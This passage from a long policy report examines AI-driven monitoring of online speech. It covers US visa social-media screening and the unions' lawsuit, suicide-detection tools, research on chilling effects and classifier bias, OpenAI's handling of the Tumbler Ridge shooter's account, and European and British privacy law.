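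The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* summarises four free-speech claims. The unions say the government monitors and punishes viewpoints, uses threats to silence people, requires visa holders to open their accounts to view when they reapply, and stops others from hearing what silenced speakers would have said. They also argue that the agencies acted arbitrarily and exceeded their legal powers.

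According to the United Auto Workers complaint, members deleted accounts or old posts, made other accounts private and avoided protests that someone might document online. Some gave up leadership roles in the unions. Others were reluctant to attend organising events, and some prospective members decided not to join. US citizens also stopped posting to avoid drawing attention to noncitizen relatives and colleagues.

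The U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York addressed some of these accounts in the *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026). One anonymous member, worried about a citizenship application, made at least one social media account private and deleted another. A second did not apply for immigration benefits because of the rule about usernames. The government's lawyers replied that the first had done the opposite of making accounts public, and that the unions had not alleged that the second intended to apply before the programme began.

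The reply about the first member may rebut a claim that the government forced someone to open an account. But it also confirms that the member hid or removed material, which is what the unions mean by a chilling effect. The unions' examples cannot show how many people did the same, because the unions selected them and no court has tested them.

The government argued more broadly that the unions had identified no member it had specifically targeted. It relied on *Laird v. Tatum*, a 1972 Supreme Court case in which people objected to the mere existence of a surveillance programme. It also said the unions had not plausibly shown that it was monitoring every foreigner in the country.

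In April 2025 USCIS posted that "EVERYONE should be on notice" and that its social media vetting "never stops". The government's lawyers argued that a reasonable person would not take statements about "everyone" as a threat. But a student deciding whether to post can't be expected to discount the warning that way, especially after seeing others arrested.

The lawyers also argued that immigration law barred the lawsuit because members could raise free-speech objections in their own deportation cases. That would help someone like Öztürk, but not people who delete their posts and so never face deportation, even though they have lost the chance to speak.

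EFF (2026) announced that on 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case. The ruling lets the lawsuit continue but does not decide whether the screening is lawful. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

### A proposal to ban sentiment analysis

*Stop the Chill* (2026), published on 27 October by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress prohibit any law enforcement agency that receives federal money from buying or using AI for "sentiment analysis" of whole populations' online speech. The ban would apply whatever the courts decide. Sentiment analysis classifies posts by attitude, for example as positive, negative or threatening.

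The proposal would apply to many local police forces because they receive federal grants. It distinguishes scanning everyone from tracking a suspect through public posts, so it appears to allow ordinary investigations, such as reading the posts of someone suspected of planning an attack.

As worded, the ban would also exclude much of the immigration screening. A consular officer who reads an applicant's posts is not analysing a whole population, and the State Department's visa office may not count as a law enforcement agency. An agency could also search for a phrase such as "Free Palestine" without measuring sentiment. The ban would apply more clearly to ICE, which in 2025 sought contractors to use AI for "monitoring and analysis of behavioral and social media sentiment".

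The proposal is a recommendation, not a bill. In June, the Office of Rep. Harriet Hageman announced a related bill that would let American citizens sue federal employees who use AI to violate their free-speech rights (*Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship*, 2026). The bill would not ban monitoring or give foreign students the right to sue. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists its last action as referral to the House Judiciary Committee on 11 June.

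### How the screening grew

Before 2025, the US government already required visa applicants to register their social media usernames. The Knight First Amendment Institute challenged the rule, arguing that it discouraged foreign filmmakers from speaking freely online or applying to visit. In 2021 the institute was still seeking the Biden administration's review of how officials used the usernames. The government keeps this information when administrations change, and a new administration may have different ideas about which posts are dangerous.

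From March 2025 the screening spread to new groups every few months.

| Date | Who came under the screening |
|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | Some student and exchange visa applicants, including those in the US on such visas during the 2023–24 campus protests |
| 30 May 2025 | Anyone seeking a temporary visa to go to Harvard, including guest speakers |
| 18 June 2025 | All student and exchange visa applicants |
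| 21 August 2025 | All 55 million visa holders, according to the State Department |
| 3 December 2025 | Skilled workers applying for H-1B visas, and their dependants |
| 11 February 2026 | About 3.5 million people who must give USCIS their usernames |

Much of this fits the original purpose, so it is not function creep. The first executive order already covered "hostile attitudes" as well as terrorism, and the Harvard cable described its checks as a pilot that would expand. The reaction to Kirk's murder is a better example of function creep, because officials used a system they had justified mainly by national security to punish remarks about a crime that happened eight months after the first order.

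Other monitoring has shifted more clearly from safety to politics. In 2022 the Dallas Morning News reported that some US colleges had used Social Sentinel to monitor student protests, although the company had sold the service as a way to find students who might harm themselves or others. A college that had bought it to prevent suicide could use the same service to monitor a demonstration.

The risk comes from more than one political party. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that in March 2021 the US Postal Service used AI tools to follow right-leaning accounts on Parler and Telegram that discussed protests against lockdowns and 5G.

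### What the screening shares with protective tools

Software that looks for suicidal posts can be adapted to look for political ones because the steps, from collecting posts to reviewing flags, are much the same. If the software uses a trained model, its operator can retrain it on different examples. If it uses a keyword search, the operator only has to change the list.

| | Facebook's suicide detection | US immigration screening |
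|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To help the writer | To decide whether the writer may enter or stay |
| Material | Posts on the company's own services | Posts from many services, including accounts that applicants must open |
| Reviewers | Company staff | Government analysts and visa or immigration officers |
| Consent | Users do not opt in | Applicants know about the checks, but refusing can cost them a visa |
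| Possible result of a correct flag | A helpline message or a wellness check | Loss of a visa, detention or deportation |

Consent is limited in both systems, despite their different purposes. People may not know that Facebook scans their posts, while visa applicants know about the screening but have little real choice. An applicant can avoid it by giving up on travelling to the United States, but a student halfway through a degree would lose much more by doing so.

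The larger difference is that a correct flag from Facebook may help a writer who is in danger, while a correct flag from the government may lead a writer who opposes its policy on Israel to lose their home and job. Missing a post that only expresses a lawful opinion endangers nobody, so no threshold makes flagging it worthwhile.

The unions argue that AI interprets context poorly and therefore flags more protected speech than a human reader would. Newer language models should make fewer of these mistakes, but they would also find more of the opinions that officials are searching for.

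## What wrong flags and missed flags cost

Someone wrongly flagged can lose a visa, spend a night in a cell or face an uncomfortable meeting with a head teacher. Monitoring can also silence people the tools never flag. Twitter users, students and union members have described censoring themselves, but most of those accounts came from campaigns and lawsuits. Research on chilling effects gives a better idea of how much people hold back.

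### What people avoid when they feel watched

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied how Wikipedia traffic changed after June 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed the US government's PRISM surveillance programme. He counted monthly views of 48 English articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "dirty bomb", from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell 19%, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

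Traffic might have been falling anyway, so Penney also fitted a model with a separate trend before and after the leaks:

views = b₀ + b₁ × month + b₂ × after + b₃ × months since the leaks + error

Here b₁ is the earlier trend, b₂ is the sudden change in June 2013, and b₃ is any change in the trend afterwards. The model showed an immediate drop of 995,085 views, about a third of May's total, but no clear change in the trend. Fighting in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to the Hamas article in two of the months. Without that article, the immediate drop was 693,617 views (24%), and views, which had been rising by 41,421 each month, began falling by 26,092 each month.

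The evidence is therefore better for a sudden drop than for a lasting one, which appears only when Penney leaves out the Hamas article. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) adds that the study counted only desktop views at a time when readers were moving to phones, which could explain a gradual decline but not easily a sharp fall in one month. Penney compared the articles with other Wikipedia pages, but he had no true control group because the news could have reached anyone. A similar study of Google searches found a fall of only 5%, so the size of the effect is uncertain even for the same event.

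In an experiment reported in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks. Each time, they randomly assigned participants to see a notification and news article that either mentioned the tracking of personal data or didn't, which helps isolate the effect of that mention. Participants then said how comfortable they felt sharing an opinion on the topic. The researchers also asked them to search for information about it and, for some topics, to answer a personal question.

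After the material about tracking, comfort with sharing an opinion fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds of being comfortable fell by 13% for searching and 23% for answering the personal question. Someone who would otherwise have had an even chance of being comfortable would have about a 47% chance for searching and a 43.5% chance for answering the question.

Random assignment rules out most other explanations, but some of the paired articles differed in more than their mention of tracking. One control article covered new abortion bans in US states, while its counterpart described women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared how their data could be used under the bans. Readers may have reacted to that danger more than to being watched. Participants who saw more tracking material over the six weeks were not consistently less comfortable than those who saw less, so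 the experiment gives little evidence that the effect builds up.

*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) tested a more direct threat in a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan. A reminder that the government might have access to online activity cut answers to politically sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points. The drop was 6.1 points among people who regularly followed foreign media and 0.9 among the rest. Assuring people that encryption protected their answers made no detectable difference. A school or company that frightens people with monitoring may not be able to get them to speak openly again by promising confidentiality.

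Not every study finds a chilling effect. Festic and colleagues cite an experiment in which teaching 500 Austrian students about data collection did not change their behaviour. They also cite an analysis of over 7 million comments on German Facebook pages that found little sign of self-censorship after a law against online hate speech took effect. In a Swiss survey, however, 20% to 45% of people reported chilling effects on their own behaviour, depending on the activity. People may overstate how much they hold back, or experiments may be too brief and artificial to detect it.

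The experiments suggest a small average effect that is larger for people with more reason to worry. None of them tested what a teenager does after learning that the school reads their diary. Even a small effect makes a detector miss the people who stay silent. The invented tool described earlier caught 90 of 100 posts showing a real risk of suicide. It would have caught about three fewer if 3% of the people who wrote those posts had stayed silent, and about 22 fewer if 25% had. In either case, the operator would have had no way of knowing.

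### Police visits and involuntary hospital stays

Wellness checks can end in death, as John Albers's did, but individual cases don't establish how often they go badly, and Facebook rarely learned the outcome of its referrals. There is much better evidence on involuntary hospitalization, which can follow a wellness check. Bolotnyy, Emanuel and Welle (2025) estimate that there are about 1.2 million involuntary psychiatric hospitalizations in the United States each year.

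People whom doctors hospitalize are usually more unwell than those they send home, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. In *A Danger to Self and Others*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) avoided this problem by using records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Some doctors there hospitalize people more readily than others, and which doctor a person sees is close to random. Two similar people can therefore get different decisions by chance, much as in a randomized trial.

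For people whom some doctors would hospitalize and others would not, hospitalization more than doubled the probability of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months. It also nearly doubled the probability of being charged with a violent crime. The researchers found signs that hospitalization disrupted people's housing and earnings, which may help explain the results.

The study covers only one county and doesn't show that hospitalization harms people whom every doctor would admit. It also doesn't measure the effect of being examined and sent home, so it can't settle whether the 72 involuntary examinations in Polk County did harm. But a flag based on one ambiguous post seems especially likely to produce a case on which doctors disagree. If so, part of the harm comes from correct flags, because a person may really have suicidal thoughts and still be safer with a friend or an outpatient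 appointment than in a locked ward.

### Why some groups get more wrong flags

Wrong flags are more common for some groups than for others. Most measurements of this come from tools that look for hate speech or "toxicity", but those tools learn from labelled examples, as suicide detectors do. Many of the models tested are old, and newer ones probably handle context better, but the older models' errors are still useful to study because researchers can trace them to the examples or the labels.

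In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that annotators were more likely to rate tweets with features of African American English as offensive. The annotators were misreading the dialect, and they marked fewer of these tweets as offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in. Models trained on the original ratings repeated the mistake and were up to twice as likely to label such tweets offensive as other tweets.

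A model can also learn a bias from accurate labels. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) studied a model trained on comments by Wikipedia editors. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, because people often used it as an insult. The model learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity, so it gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements by gay people. The researchers reduced the problem by adding harmless text containing such words to the training data.

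*Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) also found that mentioning a disability could make a classifier rate a sentence as more toxic. Gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction came up unusually often in texts about mental illness. A model trained on such texts may treat a diagnosis as a sign of danger, which is a particularly bad mistake in a tool that scans students or visa applicants.

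Reclaimed slurs are hard for these tools to classify because the same word can be an insult from a stranger and a joke between friends, and a model can't learn who is speaking to whom from labels on isolated sentences. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, ran tweets through Perspective, a toxicity detector made by Google's sister company Jigsaw. Some drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

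Both kinds of error can be a problem in languages with few labelled examples. A 2022 review by the consultancy BSR found that Meta had removed too many posts in Arabic and too few in Hebrew during the 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Some Arabic posts may also have gone to reviewers who didn't know the dialect.

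More data doesn't always make a tool accurate for every group. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) compared Facebook posts by Black and White Americans. White people used "I" more often the more severely depressed they were, but Black people did not. Models predicted depression fairly well for White users but poorly for Black users, even when trained only on Black users' posts. The words may carry less information about depression in that group. A company using such a tool would miss more Black users who needed help, and the tool's average accuracy could hide this.

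People in different cultures also disagree about what needs a response. In *Suicide, Social Media, and Artificial Intelligence*, Kennedy and Ramirez argue that a platform's detector imposes a largely Western view of suicide on everyone who uses the platform. They cite a study in which Korean students were more likely than American students to think people could predict suicide, but also believed that people had no right to prevent it. This is a good reason to involve local clinicians in deciding how to respond, but a weaker reason to ignore a desperate post, since a person in crisis may not share their country's majority view.

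An operator could narrow the gap in error rates between groups by setting a separate flagging threshold for each. But it would have to record or guess every writer's race, first language or sexuality, creating the kind of sensitive file that makes monitoring dangerous.

### What detectors miss

Some people deliberately avoid detection. A user who writes "unalive" instead of "kill" can get past a keyword list until its operator adds the new word, and by then others may have switched to another word. Tools that wrongly flag jokes about homework can also miss real despair hidden behind a joke, because the post may look just like the harmless ones Facebook used to train its model. A tool that reads only text also misses a photograph of a stockpile of pills posted with a cheerful caption.

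People who write nothing are the hardest to find. *Ethical Suicide Prevention in an Artificial Intelligence Driven Society* (Orr, van Kessel and Parry, 2023) cites research in which many people who died by suicide had never reported suicidal thoughts. The time between feeling overwhelmed and acting can also be short. If half of the people at risk post no warning, a tool that detects 90% of those who do post one finds 45% of everyone at risk, and a better classifier could raise that share only to 50%.

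A platform can also fail to act on a warning that someone has already reported. Kennedy and Ramirez describe the death of Ronnie McNutt during a Facebook livestream in 2020. His friend John Steen saw that he seemed drunk and was holding a rifle, and repeatedly reported the video to Facebook without success. Steen also called the police, but they were too late. Detection was not the main problem, because Steen had already noticed the danger.

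### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The best-documented case in which a company saw warning signs and told no one involves ChatGPT, a chatbot rather than a social network. If Facebook's reviewers dismiss a worrying post, the writer's friends may still respond to it. A ChatGPT user writes to software, so OpenAI's staff may be the only people who see a warning.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected a user's account in June 2025 and that staff reviewed it to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. According to the letter, they banned the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. The following February, the user killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school, and then herself.

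Some OpenAI employees had wanted to alert the Canadian police, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic. Victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have since brought 41 lawsuits. They claim that two reviewers saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Some of the suits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled such recommendations, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

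In November 2026 OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police. One plaintiff compares the company to a psychotherapist, who in California must protect people threatened by a patient. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist. The company is also trying to keep the shooter's messages sealed. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that it has gone to court to challenge a privacy regulator's order to produce documents. Until the messages are public, outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers missed an obvious threat or faced a close decision.

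The ban achieved little. O'Leary says the shooter had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name, even though it had a system for finding banned users who came back. By banning her without a referral, OpenAI let her know it had noticed her but alerted nobody who could have checked on her.

Alerting the police might not have prevented the shooting. They already knew about her mental health, had visited her home several times and had once seized guns there. They later returned the guns to their lawful owner, reportedly about a month before the attack. An alert about conversations involving gun violence might have stopped them from returning the guns, which is the best reason to think it could have helped. But eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and officers visiting in June might have found nothing to act on.

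OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria, because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a weapon and a date. O'Leary says the company would refer the same account today. She doesn't estimate how many harmless users it would also refer, which largely determines whether the change is an improvement. Geist (2026) drew a different lesson from the case, as the title *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* suggests. One missed killer is easy to identify in hindsight, but nobody can see which people a looser rule would have sent to the police by mistake, because OpenAI did not report them.

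### Whether contact after a flag helps

A tool can predict correctly without making anyone safer. The number of people it helps depends on every step after the flag:

people helped = flags × precision × share who accept contact × share of those whom contact helps

A tool that raises 1,000 flags with 10% precision correctly identifies 100 people at risk. If 30% of them accept contact and 20% of those who accept benefit (both rates are invented), the tool helps six people. Doubling its precision would raise that to twelve, but even perfect precision would help nobody if contact did no good.

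The most relevant evaluation comes from Weibo, a Chinese social network. In *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online* (2019), Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a model to find comments that expressed suicidal thoughts, then sent the writers direct messages offering support. Afterwards, the people who received help used fewer words about death and more about the future. This is encouraging, but the study didn't compare them with similar users who received no message. People often write in a crisis and feel better later without help, so the study can't show how much of the change the contact caused.

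The best evidence that simple contact can save lives comes from a trial that began long before social media, reported in *A randomized controlled trial of postcrisis suicide prevention* (Motto and Bostrom, 2001). The trial followed 843 people who had refused further treatment after leaving hospital. Staff sent half of them short, friendly letters for five years, asking for nothing in return. Fewer people in that group died by suicide, and the difference was clearest in the first two years. But the letters came from a hospital that had treated the recipients, and a message from a company that has been scanning someone's posts may be less welcome.

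A much larger trial shows that a plausible, gentle response can fail even when it reaches people who really are having suicidal thoughts. Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 18,882 outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire. Some were offered extra care management, some were offered an online course in coping skills, and the rest received their usual care. The offer of care management did not reduce self-harm, and people offered the course had a 29% higher risk of self-harm than those who received usual care.

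These trials involved patients already known to health services, so they can't show what would happen to strangers flagged on Instagram. But they show that a platform needs to test its response separately from its classifier. Meta, for instance, could randomly vary the wording or timing of its helpline messages and measure whether users contacted a helpline. Showing an effect on deaths would be much harder because suicide is so rare.

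### When more flags protect fewer people

Lowering a threshold flags more real cases, but this helps only if somebody has time to deal with the extra flags. In this invented example, a team can read 1,000 flags a day and picks them at random.

| | Flags a day | Real cases among them | Real cases the team reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 1,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Lower threshold | 10,000 | 90 | 9 |

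The lower threshold raises the software's recall by half but cuts the number of people the team finds by 85%. Sorting flags by urgency, as Facebook does, would avoid much of this loss, but only if the scores reliably put the most serious cases first.

US platforms must report child sexual abuse material once they know about it, and the reports eventually reach law enforcement. Cheon and colleagues cite research that found this system produced poor-quality reports and more work than police could handle. If AI companies start referring many more conversations about violence, officers may have less time for the few that describe a real plan.

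Reviewers can also stop paying attention. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where software warns doctors about drug interactions and overdue tests. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that each additional reminder during a patient's visit made a doctor about 30% less likely to accept one. Reading a message about suicide is different from dismissing a repeated drug warning, and nobody seems to have measured the effect among school counsellors or parents. But staff in Lawrence judged almost two-thirds of their alerts to be nonissues, so they have good reason to expect the same of the next one.

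Users can move to services the tool doesn't monitor. Festic and colleagues cite a study that found that use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track people, rose sharply after the Snowden leaks. This is good evidence that some people change services when they learn about surveillance. It doesn't show that suicidal teenagers do the same, although a counsellor in Vancouver has seen students find ways around Gaggle. A student who switches to a private account may be just as distressed, but the school will get fewer alerts, and the district could mistake that for success.

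## Who sets the rules for what is flagged

A school district that takes students' silence as a sign that they are safe has usually chosen the software, adjusted its settings and judged the results itself, without involving the students. Across the six cases, people have the most say over the tools that can harm them least.

| Case | Who chose the categories and threshold | Who receives the flag | Did the monitored person agree? | Can they see or contest it? | Are error rates public? |
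|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors for writers | University researchers | The writer | Yes, by using the tool | Yes, and they can ignore it | Yes, for test data |
| Samaritans Radar | Samaritans, with phrases from academics | Followers who subscribed | No | No, but they could ask the app to ignore their account | Only a reported 4% precision |
| Facebook's suicide detection | The company, with outside advice | Company staff, then sometimes emergency services | Only by accepting the terms of service | They see any helpline message, but Facebook describes no way to contest a referral | Not for suicide flags |
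| Meta's alerts to parents | Meta, and now partly a legal settlement | A supervising parent | Yes, though refusing means stricter limits | Meta describes no way to contest an alert | No |
| School monitoring | The vendor and the district | Vendor's reviewers, school staff, sometimes parents or police | Usually not | Often only after staff respond | Rarely, and mostly through records requests |
| US immigration screening | Federal agencies, under presidential orders | Visa and immigration officers | Only under threat of losing a visa | Sometimes, in immigration court | No |

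Researchers publish error rates for detectors whose worst mistake is usually highlighting something unnecessarily, but the US government publishes none for screening that can lead to deportation.

Halsband and Heinrichs accept that Facebook's users agreed to its terms, but they don't think this consent justifies everything the company does with the data. They suggest that users might explicitly accept that Facebook may call the emergency services if it identifies them as being at imminent risk. Such a request would inform anyone who read it, but a person who relies on Facebook to keep in touch with family can't easily refuse.

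### Where the rules could come from

Writers are the best judges of a warning that only they see, because they know which details they included on purpose and whom they want to avoid. Reddit users objected to health flags in a diabetes forum for this reason. Personal settings work less well when the flag has to reach a helper. Someone planning an attack would switch the tool off, and someone who feels hopeless might do the same. Users can partly avoid this problem by naming a contact while they are well. Cheon and colleagues note that AI companies already have a separate route for alerting guardians, crisis services or a contact the user has chosen. But a user's settings can't protect the relatives and friends who appear in their posts.

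A community's habits reflect knowledge that outsiders lack. For example, members of a support group may know that people there say "I want to disappear" to describe a bad week. But habits show only what most members do, and newcomers or a minority of members may need something different.

Psychiatrists can tell a company which phrases suggest a suicide plan and which describe a long illness, but how to weigh false alarms against missed deaths is a value judgement that their expertise can't settle. The company also decides which experts to consult and what to ask them. Halsband and Heinrichs point out that Facebook repeatedly mentioned its outside experts but had not published the criteria its reviewers used to decide whether a post was suicidal.

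Companies can act fastest. When users start writing "unalive", a company can update its software within days, while a legislature might take a year. Companies already make most of the rules. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 147,042 pieces of content in the EU in the first half of 2025 under its rules on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders. In the same period, authorities in EU countries sent it 1,965 orders to act against illegal content, none of which it classed under suicide and self-injury. The argument against leaving the rules to companies is that they may base their thresholds more on their own risk of lawsuits than on the risks to their users.

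Parents and schools have a responsibility for children that a company lacks, and they may recognise a frightening sentence as part of a drama assignment. But a teenager may be afraid of a parent, and a school can punish a student it has flagged. The Lawrence lawsuit shows another conflict of interest, since administrators received flags about student journalists who were reporting on them.

Legislators can bind every company, limit errors, and ban uses that no threshold can justify, such as flagging lawful opinions. Voters can remove legislators who choose badly. But laws use broad terms that companies must interpret, and a government can write rules that target its critics. Most teenagers and all visa applicants, two of the most closely monitored groups, can't vote for the legislators.

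### Learning the rules from what people post

Software could also infer a community's norms from what its members share. Criado and Such designed an assistant that does this for one user of a social network. It sorts the user's contacts into groups, such as colleagues and friends, and estimates how acceptable each topic is to each person.

The estimate, *a*, runs from 0 to 1. In the version they tested, it changes like this:

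- when a contact sends a message about the topic, *a* rises by 0.1
- with each step of time, *a* falls by 0.01

A contact therefore has to mention a topic about once every ten steps to keep the estimate steady. The assistant then combines the estimates for everyone in the group, using the harmonic mean:

group score = n / (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … + 1/aₙ)

Before the user sends a message, the assistant compares the message's score with those of earlier messages between the user and the recipient, giving more weight to recent ones. If the new message scores lower, the assistant warns the user, who can still send it. This lets two colleagues who often joke about football carry on without warnings, even if nobody else at work mentions the sport.

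A separate check looks for secrets that might spread. Suppose Alice wants to tell her family that her colleague Mary is pregnant. Nobody at their company has mentioned the pregnancy, but Alice's brother-in-law also works there, so the assistant warns her that the news could reach the office.

Criado and Such tested the assistant on 100 simulated users and 36 topics. Users who followed its advice sent 90% fewer inappropriate messages than users who posted at random, but this comparison is weak because real people don't choose topics at random. In another test, also with simulated users, the share of messages that triggered a warning settled below 25%, and the share where users ignored the warning settled below 5%. Even one warning for every five messages would annoy many people.

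The method also treats silence as disapproval. In the paper's example, a man invites his colleagues to his wedding. The assistant warns him because nobody has mentioned marriage before, but his colleagues congratulate him and the warnings stop. When he sends an obscene joke, nobody responds and the warnings continue.

If a gay employee mentions his husband and his colleagues ignore the message out of prejudice, the assistant would treat it exactly like the obscene joke. His own messages don't raise the estimates, which depend on what other people send. The harmonic mean makes this worse because it gives low scores so much weight that one silent colleague can make a topic look unacceptable to everyone. If two colleagues have estimates of 0.9 for a topic and a third has 0.1, the group score is about 0.25, although the ordinary average is 0.63.

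If a gay employee follows his assistant's advice to stop mentioning his husband, his colleagues' assistants will have even less evidence that the topic is acceptable, and they may start warning other gay employees. The designer could exempt sexuality and health from the learned rules, but then the designer, rather than the community, would set the norms for those topics.

### When established norms are unjust or missing

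Contextual integrity faces a similar difficulty because it starts from the norms a setting already has. Nissenbaum (2013) raised the objection in slides for a talk, where she defined respect for privacy as respect for entrenched norms and then called this "a terribly conservative theory."

Nissenbaum presumes that an established norm is justified, but critics can overturn it with her three-layer comparison of interests, wider values and the setting's purposes. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) accordingly defines privacy as information flows that conform to "legitimate" norms, and treats a setting's purposes as its essence. Suppose a school has always told parents when it learns that a student is gay. This established practice discourages students from confiding in teachers who could help them, so it works against the school's own purposes.

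When a technology is too new to have its own norms, the theory's supporters look for an older setting that resembles it. For example, they have compared search engines to public libraries, where people also look things up and expect librarians to keep their reading private. The choice of comparison can decide the result. One plaintiff in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist with a duty to warn, while the woman arrested in Florida says she used Claude as a diary.

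In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues that this uncertainty would favour companies if courts adopted the theory. Companies fight many privacy cases and can spend more on each than an individual can, so over time they would win more of the arguments about what the norms are. Diamantis also cites researchers who think the theory can overlook the needs of vulnerable groups, and another critic who doubts that careful analysts would reach the same conclusion from the same facts. When the Obama administration made "respect for context" a privacy principle, Nissenbaum herself expected rival interests to compete over what it meant.

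Nissenbaum's answer deals well with the charge of conservatism, since it gives people grounds to reject an unjust norm. It is less convincing as a way to settle disagreements, because two honest people can weigh a teenager's safety and independence differently. She also concedes that her theory is hard to apply to raw data such as mouse clicks, which seem to have no meaning and so fall outside its norms. A tool that inferred depression from the way someone scrolls would start with this kind of data.

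### What European and British law requires

The GDPR gives special protection to sensitive information, including information about a person's health, sexuality or political opinions. Organisations may process it only if an exception applies, such as when the person has given explicit consent or has clearly chosen to make the information public, or when there is a substantial public interest set out in law. *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025) explains that the EU's highest court treated a claim about a woman's sex life as sensitive even though it was untrue. By the same reasoning, a flag that wrongly marks someone as suicidal would probably count as health data.

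Another exception covers "vital interests", the defence that Samaritans raised under the older British law. For sensitive data, it applies only if the person the data is about is physically or legally incapable of giving consent. A platform might rely on it for a user who has just taken an overdose, but it is a poor basis for scanning everyone, because the platform can ask most users for consent first.

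The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks to children, physical and mental health, privacy and free expression. Any platform that suspects a crime threatening someone's life must tell the authorities. This duty doesn't ordinarily cover a person who is a danger only to themselves. The Act also forbids governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything their users post.

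The Act requires a platform that removes or hides a post to explain why and let the user appeal. These rights apply to restrictions on posts, accounts and payments, but not to a call to the police, so a user can have a clearer right to contest a hidden post than a police visit.

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to tackle illegal material, including posts that encourage or assist suicide. They must also protect children from material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Companies must also consider privacy and free expression. Ofcom's codes cannot recommend automated scanning of private messages, although the regulator has a separate power concerning child sexual abuse material.

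The duties in the UK's Online Safety Act mostly concern how a post might affect its readers. A man who writes that he can't go on may not be encouraging anyone else to die, so the Act does not generally require the platform to check whether he is safe. If a company chooses to send help, in the EU it may need to show that data protection law allows it to do so.

### When protecting privacy requires a search

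A duty to protect people can require the kind of scanning that privacy law otherwise discourages. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) concerned an anonymous advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian marketplace. The advertisement falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it.

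The court ruled that removing the advertisement afterwards was not enough. Before publishing, a marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse to publish unless the person described has given explicit consent or another exception applies. The marketplace therefore has to check every advertisement to find the few that expose someone.

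The court said that such checks are not general monitoring, but Woods points out that it did not explain why. Looking for anything that might reveal someone's health or sex life is much more open-ended than matching uploads against a list of known illegal images. Checking who is posting could also make it hard to stay anonymous, which would expose people who use pseudonyms to discuss an illness.

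The ruling can still be consistent with the regulators' caution about Facebook's suicide detection, because the two searches affect the flow of information differently. Russmedia's checks stop somebody from publishing a woman's sensitive data without her consent. Facebook's system takes what a person chose to tell friends, adds a judgement about their mental health and may pass it to strangers. Russmedia's checks are easier to justify if the software only blocks the advertisement and keeps no file on the woman.

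Woods thinks the court's reasoning could extend to social networks, many of which also allow anonymous posts, earn money from advertising and claim broad rights over what users publish. If it did, a daughter who wrote about her mother's cancer might have to prove that her mother had agreed. That would partly protect relatives whom a writer's own settings don't cover, but it would also make it harder for the daughter to ask for support.

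### When AI companies may tell the police

Cheon and colleagues ask when a company may pass a private AI conversation to the state without being asked. There are no settled norms for such conversations, so they start from the principle that a company should use the conversations only to produce replies. They call this a moral choice, not a finding about what users expect. They accept safety checks if the company discloses them, but say it must justify any report to the authorities.

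They then drew up eight conditions, partly by comparing three sets of US rules for breaking confidentiality in an emergency, which cover health records, stored electronic communications, and psychotherapists in California. A referral can't be justified unless it meets all the "required" conditions. A "presumptive" condition allows narrow exceptions that the company has published in advance, and a "recommended" one adds protection but isn't essential.

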